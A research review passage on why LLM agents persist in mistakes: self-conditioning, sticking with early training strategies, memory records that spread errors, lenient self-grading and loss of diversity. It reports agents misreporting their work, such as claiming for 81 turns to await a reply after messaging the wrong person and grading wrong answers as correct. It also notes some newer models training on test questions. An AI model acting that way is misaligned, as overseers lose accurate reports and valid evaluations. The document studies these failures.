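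True self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of what they had written. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They had no edited histories for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures which failures came from self-conditioning and which came from inherited errors or a model that was bad at the task.

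A false belief can spread the same way as a wrong number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report followed reasonably from its false belief that it had asked the right person.

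The same researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes runs in which an agent read such evidence and recovered.

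## Why agents stay with an early plan

An agent can fail without copying any errors. Suppose the shop's agent has planned to shorten the cache's expiry time. It changes the setting from an hour to 30 minutes, tests the change properly and correctly records that some prices are still wrong. It then tries ten minutes, and then five. Its transcript is accurate and every edit takes effect, so there is no wrong value to correct and no run of mistakes to cause self-conditioning. The agent's mistake is to keep adjusting the expiry time without checking whether it is worth adjusting at all.

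### Agents that train other models

In the largest study of this kind of persistence, *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 runs in which agents trained other language models. The runs came from PostTrainBench, a test that gives an agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model at a task such as school maths or programming. This training changes the small model's weights but not the agent's.

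Lim and colleagues define a strategy as a choice of training method, data source and sequence of stages. They count everything else, such as learning rates, data formats and bug fixes, as execution. The most common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. A variant that needs less compute trains only a small set of added weights, and the researchers count it as a different method. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good attempts.

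The 900 runs in which training began gave 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments whose methods the researchers could identify. The strategy changed in only 74 of these pairs, or 2.1%. The agent changed the method in 35 pairs, the data source in 38 and the stages in one. The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers could trace the data source in only 1,401 pairs. If the source changed equally often in the other pairs, the total would still be under 4%. Even on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems on which scores stayed close to zero, no type of agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of pairs.

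An agent that chooses well at the start should keep its plan, so a low rate of switching is not necessarily a fault. Only 16 runs changed the training method, with mixed results. In one run, the win rate on a writing test rose from about 8% to 16.7%. In another, the score fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

To show what staying can cost, Lim and colleagues split the shortfall of a run that never changes strategy into two parts:

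V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)].

V(τ) is the best score in the run, V*(s₁) is the best score possible with the run's first strategy, s₁, and V* is the best score possible with any strategy. The strategy gap is V* − V*(s₁), and the execution gap is V*(s₁) − V(τ). Suppose fine-tuning could reach at most 60 points on some test, reinforcement learning could reach 80, and an agent using fine-tuning has reached 55. Its execution gap is 5 points and its strategy gap is 20. However long the agent works, better learning rates and cleaner data can close only the execution gap.

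### Advice, review and instructions

The agents may have stayed with an early plan because they didn't know what else to try. Lim and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Opus 4.6. They chose it over newer models because those gave erratic results or trained on the test questions. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its work. With this help, the agent closed 75% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's own finished version, up from 49% without it.

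The agent still didn't change its strategy. Across three runs, each on a different test, it adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy, counting repeats. In the run on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning 11 times. The agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and launched 14 versions of fine-tuning instead.

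Human guidance had different effects at different times. A review before training on AIME changed the agent's strategy but not its tendency to stay with one. The reviewer asked the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning, and the agent agreed, even dropping the short fine-tuning stage that the reviewer had allowed. It reached its best score early, then spent the remaining time adjusting settings within the new strategy, sometimes repeating attempts listed as failures in its journal.

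The researchers also copied three runs partway through and told each copy to switch to a named alternative. They gave a second set of copies a vaguer instruction to reconsider the current strategy.

| Test | Agent's own continuation | Told to reconsider | Told what to switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
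| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

A single instruction to switch strategies improved results by up to 17.44 percentage points over the agent's own continuation. All three agents that were free to reconsider kept fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out a different strategy but don't decide to reconsider the one they have.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose the branching points and the alternatives after seeing how the runs had ended, and they tested only one run per task. The runs they copied were also weak. Three other runs with the same journal, library and evaluator, and no human instruction, averaged 77.30% on GSM8K and 62.80% on HumanEval. The switch improved a poor GSM8K run but left it below that average, so part of the 17.44-point gain may have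 only made up for poor execution that a better run would have avoided without help.

Whether an agent should change its plan also depends on how much time it has left. The reinforcement learning branch on AIME took about three and a half of the remaining five hours, so an agent with only two hours left might have been right to keep its plan.

### Fixed preference or path dependence?

Each type of agent usually started with a particular strategy. In runs where the researchers could identify the first strategy, Claude Code chose full fine-tuning 72% of the time, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, chose the variant that needs fewer computing resources 90% of the time. The difference ran in the same direction in all 28 combinations of task and small model. If chance events early in a run determined the strategy, runs of the same agent should have varied more. The first choice therefore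 looks like a fixed tendency, though it may come from the software around the model as well as from its weights. When Lim and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, a model from another company, inside Claude Code, all 24 of its completed training jobs used full fine-tuning.

An agent that keeps choosing fine-tuning might prefer it at every step regardless of its history, or it might continue because its transcript is full of fine-tuning. A fork test could distinguish these explanations. The researcher would give copies of the agent the same partly trained model and the same scores, but tell some that they had chosen fine-tuning so far and others that they had chosen reinforcement learning. Both groups would choose fine-tuning next if the preference were fixed, but path dependence would lead each group to continue with the strategy in its own history.

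Lim and colleagues didn't run this test, but some of their results are relevant. After the human review, the agent stayed with reinforcement learning, although a strong preference for fine-tuning should have made it switch back. In another AIME run, an agent that was using only reinforcement learning rejected three suggestions to add a fine-tuning stage. Both cases favour path dependence, but neither is decisive. The first agent still had the reviewer's request in its context and may just have been following it, and the second may have preferred reinforcement learning for hard maths.

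The evaluator was the same model, running in the same software, as the agent it advised. It had a different context and a different job, and it repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The model's weights therefore can't have prevented it from considering that option, though recommending a switch is easier than carrying one out.

Other results fit a fixed preference better. Of the 35 changes of method in the full set of runs, 15 were returns to fine-tuning, though an agent might also go back because the alternative had failed. Most likely, agents choose a strategy because of a preference, and the accumulated history then helps keep them on it. The claim about history needs evidence from experiments that change the history.

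### Changing what the agent has already done

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports an experiment close to a fork test, in which agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. For example, an agent had to find which organisation the curator of an event had founded. One trail of documents led from the curator to the answer, while another led through the organising committee to nothing useful. Before the agent started, the researchers filled its transcript with either ten steps along the dead end or ten steps through unrelated documents, with the same form and nearly the same length. They checked whether any of the agent's own searches reached the productive trail.

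Qwen3-Next found the productive trail in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the unrelated history and in only 23.5% with the dead end. The length of the history therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop and its content for 63.5. The other eight models always found the trail after the unrelated history. After the dead end, one of them still always found it and the other seven found it 3.6 to 17.4 points less often, so even the most affected succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The history can keep an agent on a bad line of work, but most of these models usually abandoned it. The prompt also included an instruction to continue from where they had left off, which may have kept some of them on the dead end.

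Seeing its earlier choice can make a model more likely to keep it, even when little work went into that choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. It could then change its answer, in most cases after seeing advice. It did so 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The model and the questions were the same, so a fixed preference can't explain the difference.

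Plans also form inside a single chain of reasoning. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the first 15% of correct and incorrect solutions to hard maths and science problems from several small reasoning models, and had the same model finish each one eight times. Openings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by as much as 27.5%, and openings from correct ones raised it by as much as 20.2%. Adding "wait" and "however" after a bad opening recovered at most 9.2%. As with the instruction to reconsider in Lim and colleagues' forks, a general prompt to think again did little without a better idea.

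Sun and colleagues call this a "Beginning Lock-in Effect" and found that it was largely in place 35% of the way through. The experiment shows that the opening affects the answer, but the cause could be a poor plan or just a wrong number in the opening that the model keeps using.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. The study used 20 solutions to maths problems from one 14-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, it compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. Sentences that set out a plan changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When the researchers instead cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer at once, calculations mattered most. This is probably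 because a plan largely determines which calculations follow, so the model will usually do them anyway if it has time. Sentences in which the model expressed doubt or turned back were also influential, so it could still abandon a plan partway through.

### Do agents stay because the plan is theirs?

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it could explain the agents' behaviour. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested for it by running a classic 1970s experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played an executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions, learns how that division performed and then splits another $20 million between the two.

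When the model had chosen a division that then did badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the choice. People show the reverse pattern, investing the most in a failed choice when they were responsible for it.

Barkett and colleagues did find escalation under other conditions, but that evidence is weaker. Pairs of models deciding as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one model had the final say. However, the two groups were almost equal in size, so their reported average allocations of 0.46 and 0.99 can't yield the reported overall average of 0.49. In another study, the model played an executive whose career and stock options depended on a failing division, and gave that division 69% of the money. The model had made no earlier choice, so this result is better evidence of playing a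 role than of sticking to a decision.

Two more studies found no sign that models keep to a plan out of loyalty to their own work. Xiao and Yu told some agents that a set of dead-end steps was their own and told others that the same steps were a previous assistant's, and found no detectable difference in switching. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for a sunk-cost effect, a greater willingness to continue because of money already spent. The effect was essentially zero in all twelve versions of the test, compared with about 35 points in people.

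In these investment tests, the model is asked directly whether to continue and told how badly the project is going, whereas an agent in the middle of a long run is usually deciding what to fix next. After five rounds of fine-tuning, the agent also has working scripts, clean data and a saved model for that method, so a sixth round takes less work than a first attempt at reinforcement learning. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's adoption model, which don't depend on attachment to the plan. Lim and colleagues suggest that as the context grows, recent results and system logs also distract the agent from the question of whether to change methods. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents they told to reconsider still kept fine-tuning.

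### Choosing the plan in a separate step

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, followed agents through machine-learning competitions. In one group of runs, the share of the agent's recorded reasoning that considered fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early on to about 25% by the end. One GPT-5 run refined a novel method for six attempts in a row with exactly the same accuracy. People's later attempts also became less novel, though more slowly, and for both people and agents, a more novel attempt was hardly any more or less likely to improve the score. Switching more often is therefore not a sensible goal on its own. An agent needs a way to tell when a plan has stopped improving its results, and a good alternative to move to.

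*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that tries to supply both. Before training starts, a planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers and lists possible strategies for the task. In each round, one agent picks any earlier experiment, not necessarily the latest, as a starting point and proposes a change. A second agent carries it out, and a third compares the result with the starting point. Each experiment changes only one component, such as the data or the training method, so the comparison shows the effect of that change. Choosing what to try next is therefore a separate step in every round.

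On PostTrainBench, TrainExplorer changed strategy from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. *TrainExplorer* defines a change as a new training objective or data source, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Lim and colleagues'. Both systems used GLM-5.2 to make decisions, and TrainExplorer scored 39.02 overall, compared with 31.70 for Claude Code. On AIME, TrainExplorer's best score so far rose from 13% after five hours to 33% after ten, while Claude Code's stopped improving. But the best of many attempts at 30 problems overstates performance, and TrainExplorer's final AIME average across the four small models was only 11.4%.

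In tests with one small model, both parts of the design contributed to the overall score, which fell by 5.26 points without the planning stage and by 3.55 points when experiments could change several components at once. The tests didn't measure how often the system switched strategies, so the planning stage may have helped as much by suggesting a better first strategy as by making the system more likely to abandon it.

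## How errors persist in an agent's memory

An agent that sticks with a bad plan may waste only one run, but if it saves the reasoning to memory, later runs can repeat the mistake. Suppose the shop's agent clears the cache, happens to see a correct price and saves the record "Stale prices. Cause: cache. Fix: clear it." Two months later, prices go stale on the shop's second website. The agent searches its memory before opening a log file, and this record is the top result.

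### How closely agents follow old records

When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, an agent's output tends to resemble the output in that record. Xiong, Lin and colleagues call this experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). They observed it in an agent that wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on computer networks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

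The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because similar tasks often have similar answers and even an agent that ignored its memory would show some resemblance. Changing what the memory holds is a better test. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent a small set of starting records and compared four rules for adding new ones. The figures are success rates.

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
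|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add runs that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to memory was worse than adding nothing for two of the three agents and made almost no difference for the third. The driving agent did worse than with its starting records alone even when a language model chose which runs to add. Checking runs against the right answer before adding them worked best for all three agents, but an agent in real use usually doesn't have the right answer.

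To measure how much errors in the stored records hurt the driving agent, the researchers compared it with a version that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each. The agent fell further behind this error-free version over time when it stored every run, or every run that the language model approved. With the strictest rule, it started behind but had caught up after about 2,000 tasks. Both versions retrieved the same tasks, so the growing gap must come from the stored errors.

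### When the agent grades its own work

Before the shop's agent saves its record, it may have to judge whether the repair worked. This judgment is a self-grade, a score that a model gives its own work without access to the right answer. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%.

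The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they didn't check every model's answers in the same way. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But the share of mistakes that a model fails to notice is a separate quantity, and it was still 41% for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three.

A generous grade can make a wrong record easier to retrieve. Suppose a memory holds 80 correct records, each with a score of 1, and 20 wrong ones. The search step picks each record with probability proportional to e^(2 × score). If an accurate grader scores the wrong records 0, the search picks one of them about 3% of the time. That rises to 20% if a lenient grader scores them all 1.

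The grade can also affect how much an agent relies on a record, even when the system retrieves records only by task similarity. Many systems show the agent each record's grade along with its text, and an agent is more likely to copy a repair labelled "successful" than one labelled "failed".

### How many records end up wrong

Asadolahi and colleagues combine these effects in a simple model of a memory that keeps growing. Let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

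e = e₀ + kp,

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and k, the coupling, measures how much wrong records raise it. (From here on, e stands for this error rate.) The grader admits a share l of the wrong results and a share s of the right ones.

Out of every 100 tasks, the agent gets 100e wrong, and 100el of these enter the trusted memory. It gets 100(1 − e) right, and 100(1 − e)s of these enter. The wrong share of the new records is therefore

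q(p) = el / (el + (1 − e)s).

The share of errors in memory, p, rises when the share among new records, q(p), is higher than p and falls when it is lower. It stays constant when p = q(p).

Take e₀ = 0.4, k = 0.38, l = 0.4 and s = 0.9. If old records had no influence, k would be 0 and the wrong share would be

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.70,

or about 23%. With k = 0.38, e depends on p, and substituting 0.4 + 0.38p for e in p = q(p) gives

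0.19p² − 0.548p + 0.16 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.33, so feedback raises the share that is wrong from 23% to about 33%. The agent's error rate rises from 40% to about 53%.

The function q is an urn function, so the balance is stable if the slope of its curve there is below 1:

kls / (el + (1 − e)s)² < 1.

In the example, the slope is 0.34, and the memory's error rate settles at 33% whether it starts clean or badly polluted. The error rate is permanently raised, but there is no lock-in.

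With a stronger coupling, the wrong share settles higher, and above k ≈ 0.63 every trusted record eventually becomes wrong. That can happen only if an agent whose trusted records are all wrong fails every task (e₀ + k ≥ 1), because otherwise it would keep adding correct records. Between k = 0.60 and 0.63, the wrong share can settle at either of two levels, depending on where it starts. At k = 0.61, for instance, it settles at 56% unless it starts above about 93%.

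Asadolahi and colleagues tested the model on an agent that turns questions into database queries, using the 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark. For each question, the agent saw the four most similar past attempts and their self-grades. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four was a wrong attempt graded as right, and 61% when all four were. A straight line fitted to the results gave a coupling of 0.38. The grader accepted 76% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones. With these values, the model predicts that 45% of trusted records will be wrong, close to the actual figure of 42%. With the coupling set to zero, it predicts only 28%.

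The match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The 28% figure assumes that the agent would get 32% of questions wrong with a clean memory. That rate comes from questions whose closest neighbours had caused no trouble, and those questions were probably easier. With no memory, the same agent got 47.6% of questions wrong. At that error rate and with the same grader, 43% of trusted records would be wrong even without feedback, which is closer to the observed 42% than the model's prediction is.

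The coupling has a similar weakness, because a database that confused the agent last week will probably confuse it today, whatever its memory holds. The researchers found a positive coupling within each of three difficulty levels, which helps, but three levels control for difficulty only coarsely. Wrong trusted records seem to cause some harm, because accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9% when the researchers marked down records that failed a few mechanical checks. Even without this repair, accuracy was slightly higher with the memory than without it, at 54.0% against 52.4%.

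### Tracing a failure to a record

If the shop's agent clears the cache on the second website and the prices stay wrong, its old record may have caused the mistake, but the agent might have made the same mistake without it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked for failures that memory had probably caused. They collected 355 failures across five memory designs, all on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model then compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and classified the cause.

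| Cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong record | 20% |
| It followed a valid record that didn't apply to the task | 12% |
| It misused a valid record | 13% |
| It followed one record although the memory held a better one | 8% |
| No link to memory | 48% |

Memory thus played a part in about half the failures, but stored falsehoods explain only a fifth. In one of these, a rule told the agent that a household task ends once an object sits beside a lit lamp. The run behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule and stopped too early. (Lee and colleagues' own design, one of the five, links each lesson to the run it came from.)

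Agents vary from run to run, which may explain the large group of failures with no link to memory. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. For the failures that the judge blamed on memory, the researchers did not remove the suspect record and run the task again, so the classification depends on a language model's reading of two transcripts.

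In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced errors more directly in an assistant that answers questions about long conversations with text and images. They divided its work into writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering. For each of 467 wrong answers, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct one and checked whether the final answer was then right. They could trace 394 of the errors this way. Retrieval accounted for 34% of these, writing for 18% and updating for 10%. In the remaining 38%, the assistant had what it needed and still answered wrongly.

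### Errors that survive rewriting

Many systems rewrite their memory as new information comes in, which gives them a chance to correct errors. Jiang and colleagues used a larger model to test how often such corrections happen. For each of 133 questions that the assistant could answer, they changed the relevant fact in its memory to a plausible wrong value and let the rest of the conversation run. For comparison, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

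At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory. The assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless edits, and it quoted an altered record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. The researchers kept only edits that produced the wrong answer when the model read only the altered record, so a typical error may do less damage. They also planted one error at a time, whereas an agent that doesn't detect its own mistake may write it into several records.

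A false value in one of the assistant's records raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points if another record or a stored image still held the right value, and by 68 points if nothing else did. When the assistant checked its own answers without being told whether they were right, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. When it was told that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record it had quoted appeared to support the answer.

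In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next rewrite of the memory corrected the room but kept the substance, which remained through several more rewrites although the agent kept seeing an empty pot. The claim about the substance eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the wrong room came back. The researchers selected this single run, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

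Deleting a wrong record may not be enough if the agent needs the information that the record should have contained. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents on 150 cases with a correct record, with an error in that record, and with the record removed. On one measure of task performance, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% without it, only modestly better than with the wrong one. The shop's agent, however, can find the fault without an old record because it can read the nightly job's log.

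### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents also turn past runs into general rules. Suppose the shop's agent derives the rule "for stale prices, clear the cache first". On its next job it follows the rule, happens to see a correct price again and stores the transcript as a success. When it later reviews its transcripts for lessons, it sees that clearing the cache seemed to work and writes a second rule, "clearing the cache fixes stale prices". If an engineer deletes the first rule, the transcript and the second rule remain.

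Wang and colleagues compared stored transcripts with stored rules on household, shopping and science tasks. They use the term error reproduction for a cycle in which a bad rule shapes a run and the record of that run produces a new bad rule. This cycle can continue after the original rule is gone, whereas experience-following requires the agent to retrieve the faulty record itself.

They break one round of the process into three probabilities. Let q now be the chance that the transcripts an agent is learning from include one made with a bad rule in view, α the chance that it then writes a bad rule and η the chance that the memory accepts this rule. The chance that all three happen is

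q × α × η.

Suppose 30% of learning steps use a transcript affected by an earlier bad rule (q), half of those steps produce a bad rule (α), and 80% of those rules enter memory (η). Then 12% of learning steps add a bad rule this way. Avoiding affected transcripts lowers q, and checking new rules lowers η. But a high α doesn't by itself show that bad rules cause more bad rules, because the agent might have written just as many from clean transcripts.

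The evidence that real agents reproduce errors in this way is so far only correlational. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if success was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where the agent had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. They don't report how many rules were in each group, so the gap could depend on very few cases. Hard tasks could also produce the whole pattern, because an agent working on them would repeatedly retrieve the same family of rules and often fail, which would make every rule in the family look harmful.

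A separate experiment changed the rules directly. GPT-5.5 wrote matching sets of correct and incorrect rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps, and a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, attempted the tasks. It succeeded on 40% with the correct rules, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with none. The difference between having incorrect rules and having none is about one task, so in this test incorrect rules did little harm beyond failing to help. The experiment stopped after one round, before the agent could write new rules from the results.

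Researchers could adapt the fork test to show reproduction directly. They would copy an agent's memory, add a bad rule to one copy and a harmless rule to the other, and let an agent work from each for a while. They would then delete both planted rules and see whether the agent that had the bad rule went on to write more rules with the same error. Wang and colleagues designed their own system to write new rules for each task and then discard them, but they note that errors can still return through the transcripts.

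### When the agent learns that it failed

Reusing whatever worked before doesn't have to entrench mistakes. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, simulated a memory that favours records with a good history and corrects itself. The score of each record is the share of past tasks that succeeded when the agent had retrieved it:

score = successes / (successes + failures).

The simulated memory held 100 records, each with a fixed usefulness between 0 and 1 that the agent couldn't see. For each task the agent retrieved eight records, favoring those with high scores, and its chance of success was roughly their average usefulness. After 10,000 tasks, the ranking by score had a correlation of about 0.90 with the ranking by true usefulness, slightly better than the 0.89 that Simsek found with random retrieval. A few lucky records didn't take over, because when a bad record got a high score by luck,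 the agent retrieved it more often and failed more often, which lowered the record's score.

This works because the simulation records every failure as a failure. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks after reading a right record and on 30% after reading a wrong one. With honest outcomes, the scores approach 60% and 30%, and the more the agent uses the wrong record, the more surely its score falls. Now let the agent grade itself, accepting 90% of its successes and 40% of its mistakes. The right record's score becomes

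0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%,

and the wrong record's score becomes

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%.

The order is still correct, but the gap is half as large. If the grader accepts 76% of mistakes, as it did in the database test, the scores are 84% and 80%, and it would take far more tasks to tell the two records apart.

The wrong record can score higher than the right one if the grader is especially lenient towards mistakes that agree with the memory. This is plausible because a grader that reads "Fix: clear it" in an old record may treat the record as support for clearing the cache again. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of the mistakes made after reading the wrong record, but still only 40% of the others. The wrong record then scores 90%, compared with 70% for the right record. Each use now strengthens the mistake, whereas accurate feedback would have weakened it. With the other numbers unchanged,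 the wrong record scores higher once the grader accepts more than about 61% of the mistakes made after reading it.

Honest outcomes have the same effect in the memory model of Asadolahi and colleagues. If no wrong result enters the trusted memory, l is 0 and no new records are wrong, whatever the coupling. Old errors then make up a shrinking share of the memory, even if nobody deletes them.

Simsek's simulation was a fairly weak test, however. Each record was one of eight, so under random retrieval even a perfect one would raise the success rate from 50% to about 56%, and a useless one would lower it to about 44%. Scores that close together only slightly affect which records the search step picks. A system that always picked the top few records could behave quite differently, and a record that failed on its first use might never be picked again.

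Knowing whether a task succeeded also doesn't reveal which record was responsible. Simsek simulated a useless record that the agent always retrieved together with a very good one, and both scored about 0.49. Their scores began to separate clearly only when the agent used the good record without the useless one in about 30% of tasks. In another simulation, some very useful records came up only on hard tasks, which lowered their scores. The ranking by score had a correlation of −0.33 with true usefulness.

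The method did much better with a fact that had gone out of date. In a small test with real text and a standard search model, one record about Czechoslovakia was correct for the first 100 tasks and wrong after that. The record's score fell from about 0.97 to 0.40 by around the 300th task and to 0.17 by the 3,000th. A keyword match decided whether each task had succeeded, so no language model had to act on the records or judge the results.

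Xiong and colleagues tested agents that did use a language model. They deleted records whose past uses had gone badly, judging those uses either by the right answers or by a language model. Deletion based on the right answers raised the network-attack agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%, while deletion based on the language model's judgments lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1%. The driving agent's results changed in the same directions but by less, and the hospital agent improved slightly even with the language model as judge.

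## Loss of diversity when a system retrieves its own writing

Reuse can narrow the range of a system's answers even when nothing it stores is wrong. Suppose the online shop's support chatbot answers "Which headphones are best?" from ten reviews written by people, and ten customers who ask get somewhat different lists. The shop publishes one of these answers as a buying guide, and the chatbot's search step finds the guide when the next customer asks. The headphones in the guide may all be good, but as guides replace reviews, customers may hear about fewer and fewer headphones.

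### Variety within a run and between runs

The chatbot's answers can change within one run as the shop publishes more guides. They can also vary across samples, when the chatbot answers the same question several times from the same documents, and across independent runs, when someone restarts the process from the same ten reviews.

In the simplest loop, only the variety across runs survives. Suppose a collection holds ten different documents. In each round, the system replaces them all with ten copies, each made from a document chosen at random. As with the ten-note memory discussed alongside the urn models, chance eventually leaves only copies of a single original, which can differ between runs. Answers based on these copies no longer vary between rounds or samples.

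Each original had the same chance of being the one that survived, however, so two independent runs end with different documents 90% of the time. Two random picks from the starting collection, with the first put back before the second, would also differ 90% of the time. Random copying therefore preserves the total variety but moves it from within each run to the differences between runs. The shop's customers benefit little from variety between runs because they all use the same chatbot, and the same is true of people searching the web, who all share one web.

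### Measuring diversity

For questions that ask for a list, researchers can count the distinct entities (different products, places or people) in a set of answers. If ten answers each recommend five pairs of headphones, the count can be anywhere from 5 to 50.

For the many questions whose answer isn't a list, researchers can use the same-answer rate, the share of pairs of answers that say essentially the same thing. A language model usually judges the pairs. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking only some of them saves money but can miss an exception. If one answer differs from the other nine, a random sample of ten pairs leaves it out about 8% of the time.

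Self-BLEU takes less computation because it needs no judge. It measures how much the texts in a set share short sequences of words, so a higher score means less variety. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used it to track search results as they slowly filled with generated text. But Self-BLEU can miss that two texts make the same claim in different words, and it can give a high score to two texts that contradict each other if they differ only by a "not".

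Scores that compare meaning can make the second mistake too. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, found that a common model gave a similarity of 0.94 to two sentences, one stating that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the other that he is not. They instead split answers into separate claims, grouped the claims that imply each other, and calculated

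D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Ecologists use the same formula, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to count species. Four equally common claims give D = 4. If one claim has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, D is only about 1.2.

Wright and colleagues applied this measure to 27 language models and 155 topics. Every model's answers were less diverse than the results of a basic web search, but retrieval made the answers more diverse. Retrieval may stop adding diversity if the retrieved pages come from the model's own answers.

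### Drift and selection

The copying loop loses variety through drift, which is random loss from repeatedly sampling a finite set. Pick any two documents in the new round. There is a 1 in 10 chance that they are copies of the same document. Otherwise they come from two different documents, which differ as often as any pair did before. If H₀ is the chance that two documents differ at the start, the chance after t rounds is therefore

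Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/10)ᵗ.

Diversity falls to 35% of its starting value after ten rounds and 4% after 30. With 1,000 documents, it would fall by only 1% in ten rounds.

Biologists know this process as Wright-Fisher drift, in which gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows how it applies to text. A view that appears in a share p of documents is missing from M random draws with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. With ten draws, a view in one document out of ten has a 35% chance of disappearing in the next round, while a view in five out of ten has a 0.1% chance. Rare views tend to disappear first, although the expected share of every view stays the same.

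Riis's system trains a simple statistical model on each round's text before generating the next. This is closer to retraining and model collapse than to a fixed model that reads documents. The result about drift still applies to a fixed model because it depends only on random copying from a finite set.

Selection is the loss of diversity that occurs when some documents are more likely to be reused than others. A search step may rank some documents higher, a model may rely on some more than others, or a publisher may post only certain answers. Selection can work much faster than drift. If one document in ten is six times as likely to be copied as each of the others, its expected share rises from 10% to 40% in one round, then to about 80% in the second and 96% in the third.

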